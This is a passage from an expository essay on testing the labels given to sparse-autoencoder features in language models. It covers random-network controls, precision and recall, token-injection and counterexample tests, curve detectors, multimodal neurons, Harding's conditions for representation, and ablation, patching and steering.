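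They then had the passages rewritten to keep the reasoning but remove cues such as "wait". The backtracking units from the two ordinary SAEs detected fewer than 5% of the rewritten backtracking passages, whereas the unit from one of the new SAEs detected 66%. Yet one of the ordinary SAEs had detected more of the original passages than any other SAE, averaged over the five kinds of reasoning. The rewriting specifically removed words that the ordinary SAEs' units had responded to, so the test was harder for them than for the new SAEs. This makes the comparison less fair, but it doesn't justify labelling the ordinary SAEs' units "backtracking", because that label should apply whatever words the writer uses.

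### Scores for untrained networks

A high score means more if labels for meaningless units score low. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* by training SAEs on language models with random weights. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and compared each trained model with several random versions. One was the model before training. In others, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of similar size, either throughout the model or everywhere except in the embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for tokens at the model's input and output. A language model then labelled 100 units from each SAE and scored the labels, mainly by fuzzing.

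In the largest model, scores for the random versions overlapped with those for the trained one, but in the smallest, the random versions scored lower. As a control, Heap and colleagues also ran the trained model with every token's embedding replaced by fresh random numbers, so the same word never had the same input twice. Those scores were close to chance. So the scoring does measure something, and it must be something a random network preserves as long as each word has a consistent input.

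A random network seems to preserve mainly the identity of the words. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each unit's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models, the spread increased from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties. In the random versions, units tended to respond to one or a few tokens, and the spread did not increase. The average scores did not reflect this difference.

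If content depends on selection or learning, a network with entirely random weights has no features that represent anything. Its units still receive labels that predict when they will be active. On that view, a good score for predicting activity isn't enough to show that a feature represents what its label names, even when the label is a single word.

Heap and colleagues suggest that a random network still keeps apart things that were already separate in its input, and that an SAE may correctly describe this simple computation. They do not conclude that SAEs fail on trained models. Their explanation is a reasonable defence of SAEs, but it supports only minimal labels.

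Some earlier studies did find differences between trained and random models. Heap and colleagues report that Bricken and colleagues found in 2023 that scores separated trained from random models with a single layer, which agrees with the larger gap Heap and colleagues found in the smallest model they tested. Karvonen and colleagues found in 2024 that SAEs recovered much more meaningful structure from models trained on chess games than from random ones. Heap and colleagues reply that chess is unlike language, where a concept often corresponds to a rare word. A knight fork (a knight attacking two pieces at once) need not be rare, and no single symbol in the record of a game stands for it. Chess may therefore be the more relevant comparison for someone defending a deep label, since the label can't get a good score just by standing in for a word.

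Korznikov and colleagues used a trained language model and randomised parts of the SAE instead. In their best-known comparison, the SAE's decoder directions had to stay close to random starting points. Its labels scored 0.88 on average, against 0.90 for a fully trained SAE. However, "close" meant a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, which leaves considerable room to learn. Two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The SAE's encoder could also learn which texts should activate each unit.

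Fixing the encoder at random values is a stricter test. About 30% of the units in that SAE still had labels that scored above 0.7, while the trained SAE's labels averaged 0.90. So training raises the scores, but a fairly high score for one unit isn't strong evidence that training gave the unit its meaning. One of the best-scoring labels from the partly random SAEs was "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals".

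### Counting surface rules and concepts

We might still ask how many units need a deep label at all. Wang and colleagues tried to count them in SAEs trained on one layer of Qwen3.5-9B-Base, a language model with 9 billion weights. They drew 1,000 units at random from the 65,536 in each SAE and collected ten passages that strongly activated each unit, all from different documents. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, then assigned each unit to one of three levels:

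- **Level 0:** no reusable rule covers at least six of the ten passages.
- **Level 1:** a single surface rule explains at least eight. Surface rules include exact words, fixed phrases, names, punctuation, markup and local syntax.
- **Level 2:** one coherent semantic or functional concept is the best explanation for at least six.

A unit counted as high-level only if it reached level 2 and no single surface rule was sufficient. The judge did not know which type of SAE a unit came from or how active it was.

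| Type of SAE | What it encodes | High-level units per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | Single tokens | 172 |
| Temporal | Single tokens, with some units trained to stay similar between neighbouring tokens | 168 |
| Mean-Chunk | The average over a passage | 348 |
| Joint-Chunk | The average over a passage, also used to predict the next or previous one | 295 to 344 in three settings |

Chance alone could hardly explain the difference between 172 and 348 in samples of this size. Averaging over a passage also plausibly makes single words less important, which is why Wang and colleagues designed the new SAEs this way.

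The other 828 BatchTopK units include some for which the judge found no rule, so they do not all respond to surface patterns. The 172 units may not represent the concepts that the judge named, because the judge saw only passages that strongly activated each unit. Other labels based on top examples have the same weakness. A unit can pass if six of its ten passages are about someone changing a plan, even if it does not activate on most other passages about changed plans. In Zhang and colleagues' terms, a concept is a set of inputs, and a label must cover the inputs inside the set and exclude those outside it. The count tests coverage of some strong examples but does not test exclusion.

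The criteria are also somewhat easier to meet for a concept than for a surface rule. A concept has to cover six passages, but a surface rule has to cover eight to put a unit in level 1. Several surface rules can't disqualify a unit together, and the instructions allow related words to occur alongside a concept. A unit that responds to "wait", "hold on" and "actually", and to nothing else about reconsidering, might therefore count as high-level, even though this is the phrase label from the original four, which describes only wording.

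The numbers also depend on the judge. In the audit by Kou and colleagues, human and language-model judgments differed even on whether revision became more or less common during training. DeepSeek V4 Flash had a harder task because it had to invent a concept as well as apply it. It judged every SAE with the same instructions and wasn't told the type, so the difference between the types is probably more reliable than the estimate that about one in six BatchTopK units is high-level.

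## Tests that vary the input

A label based on the inputs that activate a unit most strongly is a hypothesis. Researchers can test it with inputs for which rival labels predict different activity. Some of these inputs should keep the surface pattern but remove what the deep label names, like the sentence about trains that wait at a station. Others should do the reverse, like a correction without the word "wait".

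| The word without reconsidering | Reconsidering without the word | Label that fits both results |
|---|---|---|
| Active | Silent | The word "wait" |
| Silent | Active | Reconsidering |
| Silent | Silent | Something narrower, such as "wait" used to take back a step |
| Active | Active | Something broader, or a list that includes both |

Researchers need both kinds of input. If they tested only the sentence about trains and the unit did not activate, the unit might represent reconsidering, or it might respond only to "Wait" with a capital letter and a comma.

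### Precision and recall

Real units rarely respond always or never, so we have to count. A unit's precision, relative to a label, is the share of the inputs activating it that fit the label. Its recall is the share of the inputs fitting the label that activate it. False positives (activity where the label doesn't apply) lower precision, and false negatives (silence where it does apply) lower recall. If a fraction π of all inputs fits the label, and the unit is active on a fraction *R* of those and a fraction *f* of the rest, then *R* is the recall and

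$$
\text{precision}=\frac{R\,\pi}{R\,\pi+f\,(1-\pi)}
$$

Suppose a unit is active on 90% of passages that contain reasoning and on 5% of other passages, and only 1% of text is reasoning. In a sample of 10,000 passages, the unit is active on 90 of the 100 that contain reasoning and on 495 of the other 9,900. Only 90 of those 585 passages contain reasoning, so the unit's precision is about 15%. On a test set with equal numbers of both kinds, the same unit would have a precision of about 95%.

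High precision is possible even for rare things. In their 2023 study of a one-layer language model, Bricken and colleagues described a feature for Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens at which the feature was active. According to the formula, the feature was about 3,300 times as likely to be active at an Arabic token as at any other.

Contrast sets of equal size can hide low precision, and detection scores based on random texts can hide low recall. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) tests recall directly by having a language model write new texts similar to those that activate a unit. Many units that were easy to interpret from their examples often failed to respond to the new texts, and average recall was lower in larger SAEs.

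Labels shared by several units are another warning sign. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) reports that many distinct SAE units can be given the same explanation. If three units labelled "reconsidering" are never active on the same passage, their recalls add up to at most 100%, so at least one of them misses at least two thirds of the passages its label covers.

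*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang et al., 2023) measured both kinds of error in an earlier generation of labels, which GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL. The paper sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 labels with a simulation score of at least 0.8. It summarised each label's performance by its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is low if either is low. (The invented reasoning unit above would have an F1 score of 0.26.) Even these top-scoring labels had high error rates.

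Huang and colleagues used GPT-3.5 in their evaluation, and most of its mistakes involved labels about spelling or other aspects of form, because it receives tokens rather than individual letters. This can distort comparisons of labels by depth, because minimal labels will look worse than they are if their test texts are wrong more often than those for deep labels.

### Why an SAE might keep the cue

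There is some theoretical reason to expect SAEs to find units for words more easily than units for reasoning. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, by Ma, Liang and colleagues, presents a simplified model in which the activations *h* for a reasoning text have two parts:

$$
h=a\,v_1+b\,g
$$

The first part is a cue, such as the word "wait", which has the same direction *v*₁ in every text. The second part, *g*, is everything that varies between texts, such as the steps and the phrasing. It has a random coordinate along each of *n* other directions, all at right angles to each other and to *v*₁. Each coordinate has a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 1/*n*, so the expected squared length of *g* is 1 for any *n*.

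The decoder in this model already has a unit for every direction, so without a penalty on activity it could reconstruct *h* perfectly. With a penalty of λ times the sum of the activities' sizes, the best solution reduces the size of each coordinate by λ/2 and sets any coordinate smaller than λ/2 to zero. The cue keeps a size of *a* − λ/2, provided that it was larger than λ/2 to begin with. The rest consists of *n* coordinates with a typical size of *b*/√*n*. As *n* grows, these become smaller and more of them disappear. The theorem puts an upper limit on the expected squared length of what remains of them, which we can call *S*:

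$$
S\le b^2\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u},\qquad u=\frac{\lambda\sqrt{n}}{2b}
$$

(Here π is the usual constant, not the share of inputs.) For example, if *a* = *b* = 1 and λ = 0.5, the cue keeps three quarters of its size, or 56% of its squared size, whatever *n* is. The table gives the limit for two values of *n*, along with the exact result from a formula in the proof.

| Directions *n* | Typical coordinate | *u* | Limit on the squared length kept | Exact value |
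|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.25 | 1 | 48% | 15% |
| 100 | 0.10 | 2.5 | 1.4% | 0.2% |

Ma, Liang and colleagues prove a similar result for SAEs that keep only a fixed number of the largest coordinates.

The calculation is sound, but its result depends largely on the assumption that the varying part has no direction of its own. If all texts in which someone reconsiders also shared a direction, the SAE would keep that direction for the same reason that it keeps the cue. Mathematically, *v*₁ need not stand for a word. So the theorem shows what would happen if reasoning had no common direction, but part of our question is whether it has one. Ma, Liang and colleagues offer the model only as motivation for their experiments, and acknowledge that it leaves out how an SAE learns its directions.

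### Selecting candidates and injecting tokens

For their experiments, Ma, Liang and colleagues defined a genuine reasoning feature by three conditions. It must be reliably active on text that involves reasoning and much less active on other text. It must not respond to text without reasoning just because that text contains phrases typical of reasoning. And its activity must remain stable when the wording of a text changes but the reasoning stays the same.

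They used contrast sets to find candidates. The reasoning texts came from a collection of worked solutions to hard mathematics problems and another of step-by-step answers to general questions, and the comparison texts came from a general collection of English text. They took 1,000 texts from each collection, cut them to at most 64 tokens, and recorded each unit's highest activity in every text. For each unit, they calculated Cohen's *d*, the difference between its averages on the reasoning and comparison texts divided by the pooled standard deviation, and kept the 100 units with the largest values. They tested 22 configurations, varying the model, the layer, the reasoning collection and the ranking method.

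The candidates' average *d* ranged from 0.68 to 1.04 across the 14 main configurations, which statisticians conventionally call medium to large. But the candidates did not detect reasoning very well. In one configuration, the researchers instead ranked units by how often a random reasoning text activated them more than a random comparison text did. For the top 100 units, this happened in only 67% of pairs on average, compared with 50% by chance. Many candidates would therefore have been unlikely to meet even the first condition.

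To test the second condition, the researchers identified the tokens on which each candidate was most active and added a few of them to ordinary texts. In some versions, they put three tokens at the beginning, scattered them through the text or replaced other words with them. In others, they used two- and three-token sequences or included the words that usually come before the token. They compared 500 altered texts with 500 unaltered ones and classified each candidate by its largest response to any of eight versions.

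The results below come from four configurations. A large response means a *d* of at least 0.8, and a medium or small response means a *d* between 0.2 and 0.8.

| Model and layer | Reasoning texts | Large response | Medium or small | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, layer 17 | Mathematics | 58 | 32 | 10 |
| Gemma-3-12B, layer 22 | Mathematics | 23 | 22 | 55 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, layer 19 | General | 25 | 34 | 41 |
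| Gemma-2-2B, layer 13 | General | 1 | 42 | 57 |

Between 45% and 90% of candidates responded in the main configurations. The abstract gives this range for all 22 configurations, but the appendices include two with 43% and one with 96%. More importantly, the candidates counted as responding varied widely. One with a small response may depend mostly on the surrounding text, and only one candidate in Gemma-2-2B had a large response in the configuration above.

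The average can also exaggerate the effect. In Gemma-3-12B at layer 22, the candidates' median activity was 26 on ordinary texts, 69 after three words were injected and 144 on mathematical reasoning, so typical activity after injection was less than half of what it was on reasoning. The averages were 417, 550 and 558, which make the injected words look almost as effective as a reasoning text.

Researchers can look for trigger words more directly in a unit's weights, without collecting any texts. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, multiply the direction that a unit's encoder reads by the model's embedding for each token. The tokens with the highest results should be those that switch the unit on. Liu and Deng then measure the share of units that favour a coherent group of tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, this share is very high in the first layers but negligible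 after the first third of the model.

Units in later layers may still respond to words. Halfway through the same model's 32 layers, Ma, Liang and colleagues found that 83% of candidates from mathematical texts and 67% from general texts responded to injected tokens. By that point, earlier layers have transformed the embeddings, so a unit can depend on a word without using the word's original embedding. Liu and Deng's method therefore can't rule out a word label in the middle of a network, though it can support one.

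### Counterexamples from a language model

Ma, Liang and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to test candidates with negligible responses to injection. Gemini received a candidate's strongest tokens and some reasoning texts that activated it, and suggested what pattern the candidate might detect. Gemini then wrote five texts that had the pattern but no reasoning, and five paraphrases of the reasoning texts that avoided the pattern. The researchers ran all ten through the model that contained the candidate.

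A text without reasoning counted as a false positive if the unit's activity exceeded half of its highest value on the original reasoning texts. A paraphrase counted as a false negative if the activity stayed below a twentieth of that value. The procedure ended once Gemini had found three of each, or after ten rounds. Gemini then classified the unit as a genuine reasoning feature or not. The researchers tested up to 20 units per configuration, for a total of 248 in the main experiments. Gemini classified none of them as genuine, with high confidence for 236.

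Some of the counterexamples are convincing. Unit 4010 in Gemma-3-4B was as active on "First, I need to wipe the table" as on the plan for a calculation. It did not activate on a paraphrase that began "Start by noting the 7 marbles Olivia has originally" and went on to add two more. Both results fit a unit that responds to the phrase "First, I need to" rather than to reasoning.

Others are less clear because the supposedly non-reasoning texts contain reasoning. In one false positive for unit 14872, someone checks a car's tyres by looking up the recommended pressure and working out which tyre is low. In one for unit 4510, a prisoner plans to reach a ventilation shaft before the guards return. These texts count against "abstract reasoning" as a label, but they would fit "planning what to do next".

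Some paraphrases have the opposite problem. One of the texts that activated unit 491 discusses where ethical issues might arise in AI development, starting with the data. Its paraphrase states only that the risks are most prominent during data collection. This keeps the conclusion but loses the steps that led to it, so it isn't clearly a mistake that the unit didn't activate. Gemini wrote these texts and also made the final judgement. The audit by Kou and colleagues is a reason to be cautious about leaving such decisions to one language model.

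The researchers also increased the activity of the three highest-ranked units at layer 22 of Gemma-3-12B. They added each unit's direction to the model's activations at twice the unit's highest recorded activity, then tested the model on AIME 2024 (30 competition mathematics problems) and GPQA Diamond (difficult multiple-choice science questions).

| | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 26.7% | 37.9% |
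| Unit 1053 increased | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| Unit 0 increased | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| Unit 578 increased | 26.7% | 33.3% |

The abstract refers to "minimal changes", and the conference's summary for general readers says that changing the units had little effect on performance. Both understate the fall from 37.9% to 13.6% on GPQA. The main text is more accurate and also mentions "degradations". GPQA questions have four options, so two of the modified models did worse than guessing, perhaps because they often failed to give a usable answer. The AIME results are less informative, since the fall to 20.0% is a difference of two problems.

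These falls don't show that the units represent reasoning either, because such a strong push could damage the model whatever the direction represents. The researchers could have tested this by pushing equally hard along random directions and comparing the results.

### Whether any feature could pass

Some philosophers would object to the conditions themselves. A unit that responds to phrases typical of reasoning when no reasoning is present fails the second condition. On Neander's theory, this response is good evidence that the unit represents the phrases. But on Millikan's, the unit could represent reasoning and still respond to such phrases by mistake, as the frog does when it snaps at pellets.

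The procedure could also reject quite a good detector. Suppose a unit correctly stays inactive on 90% of the texts Gemini writes to produce false positives. Over ten rounds Gemini would write 50 such texts, and the chance of at least three false positives would be 89%. Because Gemini tries to find difficult texts, the unit's precision on ordinary text could be much higher.

Most units failed faster than this. The paper reports the number of rounds for 153 units, and three quarters of them needed at most two. For these units, Gemini therefore found three false positives and three false negatives in at most ten attempts at each. A unit that fails three times in ten is a poor detector of what its label describes, even on difficult texts, unless many of the texts are faulty.

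The study has no positive control, a feature already known to meet the conditions, so we can't tell whether the procedure would recognise a genuine reasoning feature. Korznikov and colleagues ran the opposite kind of control when they randomised parts of an SAE to see whether poor units could get good scores. To check whether a good unit would pass, researchers could construct an artificial one that is active exactly where a panel of readers finds reasoning, then ask Gemini to refute the reasoning label without telling it how they made the unit. They could also try the procedure on a unit with a less contentious label, such as the name of a famous building.

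The sample may have excluded better features, because sixty-four tokens are often too few to contain both a step and a later decision to retract it. Many of the rejected units responded to phrases that introduce an answer, as one might expect if the texts came mostly from the beginnings of solutions. Ma, Liang and colleagues also acknowledge that information about reasoning could be spread over many units, none of which would pass alone. Their results are strong evidence against calling these particular units reasoning features, but much weaker evidence that the models have none.

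### Revising a label

Counterexamples can improve a label as well as refute it. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) argue that automatic labels are often too broad and ignore that one unit may respond to several things. They search for sentences that are similar to the activating ones but don't activate the unit. They also split each label into components and revise it repeatedly, exploring alternative revisions in a tree. They report that this improves the labels, and their stricter evaluation revealed biases in existing methods. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* gives guidelines for labels that hold across a broader range of activating contexts.

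For example, a researcher might first label the "wait" unit "reconsidering". If the unit is silent when a writer corrects a step without saying "wait", the researcher can narrow the label to "reconsidering introduced by 'wait'". If the unit is also active in text about trains that wait, the label might become "the word 'wait'".

Revision can go too far, however. Suppose the unit is also active at "weight" in a few texts about fitness. The researcher could change the label to "'wait', or 'weight' in texts about fitness", which would fit all the evidence. But if every false positive is added to the label, the disjunction problem returns, because no activation would count as an error.

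Testing a description on new texts can guard against exceptions that fit only a few chance cases in the first set. But if a unit regularly responds to "weight", adding "weight" to the description improves precision and recall whether the response is part of the unit's content or a regular error. Deciding between the two requires a rule for determining content, such as Neander's or Millikan's.

### Curve detectors

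Minimal labels can remain very accurate when researchers vary the input. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata et al., 2020) studied ten neurons in InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. Each appeared to respond to curves in a particular orientation. The researchers sorted hundreds of natural images by hand to see what the neurons responded to at different levels of activity, not just the highest. They also drew artificial curves to vary radius and orientation independently.

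The neurons responded to curves with a wide range of radii, but each preferred its own orientation. When the researchers rotated a curve, one neuron's activity gradually fell while the activity of a neuron that preferred a neighbouring orientation rose. Colour, brightness and texture made little difference, which resembles the constancies in animal perception. The label "curve in this orientation" therefore predicted when each neuron would respond and when it would stop.

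Strong activity in the neurons nearly always meant that a suitable curve was present, but weak activity was a less reliable sign. The neurons also responded more to curves with many short lines at right angles to them, like the teeth of a comb, and Cammarata and colleagues could not explain why. A label can still be good if it leaves out some influences on a neuron's activity.

Curves are easier to vary systematically than examples of reasoning. A curve has a simple mathematical description, so a program can draw thousands of curves and change one property at a time. No comparable formula exists for text in which someone reconsiders, so anyone who rewrites such text has to judge whether it still shows someone reconsidering.

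The drawn curves also test a deeper label, such as "the edge of a rounded object". A thin line on a blank background can activate a curve detector without being the edge of anything, which favours "curve" under a producer rule. But the network learned from photographs, in which curves help to identify wheels, heads and cups. If later layers used the neuron to find such objects, a consumer rule could still assign the deeper label and count the response to the drawn line as an error.

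### Photographs, drawings and written names

Some neurons respond to inputs that have no visual shape in common. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh et al., 2021) describes a neuron in CLIP, a model that learned to match images with their captions. The neuron responds to photographs of someone dressed as Spider-Man, drawings of the character and an image of the word "spider". Other neurons each respond to photographs, drawings and the written name of a particular person. In 2005, Quiroga and colleagues reported a similar cell in a patient's brain, which responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her and her written name.

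This is much stronger evidence for a deep label than a collection of similar photographs would be. A label that mentions only a red and blue costume, or only letters, cannot explain why the neuron responds to both the costume and the word. However, the neurons are not perfectly selective. For example, the one for Donald Trump also responds more weakly to people who worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence.

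CLIP is easy to fool because it responds to written words. When Goh and colleagues attached a handwritten "iPod" label to an apple, the model classified the apple as an iPod. In another test, they placed dollar signs over a picture of a poodle, and the model classified it as a piggy bank. One of CLIP's neurons responds to both piggy banks and strings of dollar signs.

If the piggy bank neuron represents a piggy bank in the scene, its response to the dollar signs in the poodle image is an error. If it represents money as a subject, its response may be correct, and the error occurs when the model uses the subject to classify the object. Similarly, the Spider-Man neuron could represent the character or the broader property of having something to do with him.

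CLIP's training gives some support to the broader labels. It rewarded the model for matching images with captions, and a caption may well mention a word that is legible in the picture. But the training also suggests a minimal alternative, that the neuron could represent what words to expect in the caption. It would then respond to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and pictures of his name because all three tend to have captions that contain "Spider-Man".

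### The same feature in several languages

Translating a text replaces nearly all the words but keeps most of the meaning, much as replacing a photograph with a drawing changes the image but keeps its subject. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton and colleagues (2024) found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature was active on descriptions of the bridge in English, Japanese, Chinese, Greek, Russian and other languages. It was also active on photographs of the bridge, although the researchers had trained the SAE only on activations from text. No single word in the input can explain all these responses.

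Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, measured how common such sharing is. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the same paragraphs in English, French and Chinese and recorded which features were active in each version. For each pair of languages, they divided the number of features active in both versions by the number active in at least one. As a baseline, they did the same for unrelated paragraphs in the two languages. Translations shared a much larger fraction of features than unrelated paragraphs did, mainly in the middle layers, while the first and last layers were more specific to each language. The fraction shared by translations was lower in a smaller model.

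We could test the "wait" unit by translating the solutions in which it is active, along with the problem about the trains, into French and Chinese. If the unit were active in the solutions but inactive for the trains in every language, the word label would be wrong. However, the numbers in "17 × 6 = 112. Wait, 17 × 6 is 102" are the same in all three languages, so the unit might be responding to two different results for one product. We should therefore also include a correction that doesn't repeat the product and a text that gives both results without correcting either.

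More than one label would still fit a unit that passed this test. The unit might respond to a list of phrases such as "wait", "attendez" and "等等", much as the toad's cells might represent a long list of image sizes. Testing it on corrections that contain none of these phrases would help to rule this out. But if the unit passed that test too, it could represent the correction in the text, a change in what words are likely to come next, or an actual mistake in the previous step. Further texts can distinguish between two of these only if they include cases where one is present without the other.

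The process label is harder to test this way, because the same text normally produces the same activations whether the model wrote it or only read it.

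## Tests that follow what the network does with a feature

Changing the input can show when a feature is active, but not whether anything later in the network responds to it. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes two small circuits that illustrate the difference. Both take four inputs, each 0 or 1, and output 1 when an even number of the inputs are 1.

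- **Circuit A:** One part checks whether the first two inputs match, and another checks whether the last two match. The output is 1 if these parts agree.
- **Circuit B:** One part checks whether the first two inputs match. Another computes the answer from all four inputs, and the output copies that answer.

The part that compares the first two inputs behaves identically in both circuits on every input, but nothing in circuit B depends on it.

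Trained networks can also contain information that they don't use. Wu points out that a state can carry a lot of information about something without having any role that depends on that information, much as tree rings carry information about a tree's age. Even random networks preserve information about their inputs. *Mechanistic?* (2024) reports that in badly designed experiments, many probing methods seemed to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained ones.

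In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) distinguish a unit's receptive field (the input it responds to) from its projective field (its effect on the output). Recording a unit's activity reveals only its receptive field. For example, a unit could be highly active on photographs of pandas and still make the answer "panda" less likely.

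### Harding's three conditions

Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, combines evidence about both. She proposes three conditions for a pattern of activations to represent a property, and regards them as building blocks for a theory of content, not a complete one:

- **Information:** The activations carry information about the property.
- **Use:** The system uses this information to perform its task.
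- **Misrepresentation:** An activation can, at least in principle, represent the property wrongly.

Each condition calls for its own experiment. To test for information, researchers train a probe and try it on new inputs. In the 2023 version of her paper, Harding explains why a successful probe is enough:

$$
I(Z;h)=H(Z)-H(Z\mid h)\;\ge\;H(Z)-L
$$

Here *H*(*Z*) is our uncertainty about the property before we see the activations *h*, and *L* is the probe's expected loss. *H*(*Z*) − *L* is a lower limit on *I*(*Z*; *h*), the information that the activations carry about the property. If half of a set of texts contain a retraction, *H*(*Z*) is 0.69. If the probe's loss is 0.20, the activations remove at least 0.49 of that 0.69, or about 71% of our uncertainty.

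To test whether the network uses information about a property, researchers have to remove that information and see whether the output gets worse. They don't know how the later layers use the activations, so Harding uses probes as stand-ins for those layers. After the removal, every probe that could plausibly resemble the later layers should predict the property with less confidence, while the outputs of probes for other properties should stay nearly the same.

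The output should also get worse in the way we expect. For example, a model that continues "the man with the children" may give "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If we remove the information about whether the subject is singular, the two should become about equally likely. If the model switches to "was" instead, its performance may have fallen, but this isn't evidence that it was using that information.

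The test for misrepresentation starts with an error the model makes. In Harding's invented example, the language model BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that this is because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher changes the activations so that probes classify the word as a noun, again leaving other properties alone. If the explanation is correct, BERT should now assign a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical.

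*Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects this last condition, arguing that representation and misrepresentation alone don't explain anything. It also objects that Harding ties representation to a particular task, which makes her claims less general. Whether or not misrepresentation belongs in a definition, it matters for choosing a label, because which activations are errors depends on the label. Suppose the "wait" unit is active after a correct step. If it represents "the last result is wrong", reducing its activity there corrects an error and should improve the model's answers. But the answers could also improve if the unit correctly represents the word and later layers rely too heavily on the word as a sign of a mistake. To tell these explanations apart, we would have to check whether the change also makes the model worse at quoting the sentence.

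### Removing a property from the activations

Iterative null-space projection is a method for removing information. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains it with a model that has to choose between singular and plural verbs. In this example, the method removes information about whether a word is inside a relative clause, such as "that the dogs chased".

1. Train a linear probe to detect the property.
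2. Remove from every activation the component that the probe uses, so that the probe gives the same answer for all of them.
3. Train a new probe on what is left, and repeat until no linear probe succeeds.
4. Run the rest of the model on the altered activations and compare its choice of verb with the original.

Harding cautions that the method removes only what linear probes can find, and a non-linear probe can sometimes still recover the property. So if the output doesn't change, the later layers may be using information about the property that the method didn't remove. Harding also cautions that the method isn't guaranteed to leave other properties intact.

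We can see why from the geometry. If a probe reads the property along a direction *u* of length one, the altered activation is *h*′ = *h* − (*h*·*u*)*u*. Another probe, which reads a different property along *v*, now gets

$$
h'\cdot v=h\cdot v-(h\cdot u)(u\cdot v)
$$

Let *u* be the direction for "someone is reconsidering" and *v* the direction for the word "wait". Removing *u* leaves the reading along *v* unchanged for all activations only if the two directions are at right angles. The two properties often occur together, so their probes may well have similar directions. If *u*·*v* is 0.6 and an activation measures 2 along *u*, removing *u* lowers the reading for "wait" by 1.2. If the model then performs worse, it may have been using the word "wait" rather than whether someone is reconsidering.

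The method therefore can't, by itself, distinguish the content we have in mind from other content correlated with it. Harding still thinks the method gives coarse evidence of use. Researchers can strengthen this evidence by comparing the effect with the effect of removing random directions, or by testing the model on texts that have one property without the other.

### Ablation, patching and steering

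Most experiments on individual features change them directly. In ablation, a researcher runs the model on a text, sets the feature to zero at one layer, and runs the later layers on the changed activations. For an SAE unit, this means subtracting the unit's activity times its direction from the model's activations. If the output changes, the model's output on that text depended on the feature.

Melander and colleagues used an SAE to find groups of channels in an image classifier that together affect particular answers. A channel is a set of neurons that respond to the same pattern in different parts of an image. When they ablated (removed) the 2% of channels most important for "black widow", the network became much worse at recognising black widows but not other things. When they kept only the selected channels, it could recognise black widows but little else. This shows that the channels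 matter for the answer "black widow", but not whether they represent the spider, its shape or a red mark on a black background.

In activation patching, the researcher replaces a feature's activity with the value it had on another input. Geiger and colleagues call this an interchange intervention, and it distinguishes their two circuits. Both output 0 on the inputs 1, 1, 0, 1 and on 0, 1, 0, 0. Suppose we run each circuit on 1, 1, 0, 1 again, but set the part that compares the first two inputs to "no match", the value it had on 0, 1, 0, 0. Circuit A's output changes to 1 because its two comparing parts now agree, while circuit B's output remains 0.

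For a language model, we can choose two texts that share one candidate content and differ in another, but are otherwise alike in relevant ways. For example, two solutions might both contain "wait", once after a wrong step and once after a correct one. If the unit is equally active in both, patching it changes nothing, and the unit can't be giving later layers information about whether the step was wrong. If its activity differs, and patching it makes the model retract the correct step, then later layers use it as a sign of more than the word. Harding adds that patching assumes the replacement value was correct, so if the model misrepresented the text that the value came from, patching would copy the error.

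Steering means adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations, often more than the feature would normally contribute. It doesn't need a second text, but adding a large multiple can disrupt the model regardless of what the direction represents, as may have happened with the supposed reasoning units in Gemma.

| Intervention | Change to the feature | What an effect on the output supports | What remains open |
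|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | Set to zero | The output depended on the feature | Which of several correlated contents mattered |
| Patching | Replaced by its value on another text | Later layers respond to a difference between the texts | Which difference, if there are several |
| Steering | Raised or lowered by a chosen amount | The feature can push the output this way | Whether it does so at normal levels |

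When ablation has no effect, that is also hard to interpret, because other parts of the network may compensate.

### Why steering may only produce the word

Suppose we strengthen the "wait" unit while a model solves a problem, and the model writes "Wait" and goes back over its last step. This doesn't establish that the unit represents reconsidering, because there is a simpler explanation.

Each layer of a language model adds its result to a running total, called the residual stream. From the final total, the model computes a score for every token, called a logit, and a token's probability is proportional to *e* raised to its logit. Anything we add at an earlier layer stays in the total unless a later layer cancels it. If we add α times the unit's direction *d*, and the model computes the logit for "wait" by multiplying the total by a list of numbers *u*, that logit rises by about

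$$
\Delta\,\text{logit}(\text{wait})\approx\alpha\,(d\cdot u)
$$

apart from a rescaling before the last step. This happens even if every later layer ignores the unit. An increase of 4 multiplies the odds of "wait" by 55, so a probability of 1% becomes about 36% if the other logits stay the same.

Once the model has written "Wait", the word becomes part of the text it continues. In its training data, "Wait" often came before a correction, so the model may now check for a mistake, and it might find a real one. But we could get the same result by typing "Wait" ourselves, without changing the unit. The strings of "wait wait wait" that Troitskii and colleagues produced fit this explanation.

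We could insert "Wait" by hand into the unmodified model's solution and see whether steering adds anything further. We could also steer the model but prevent it from writing "wait" or similar expressions. If it still retracts more of its results, the unit does more than promote the word.

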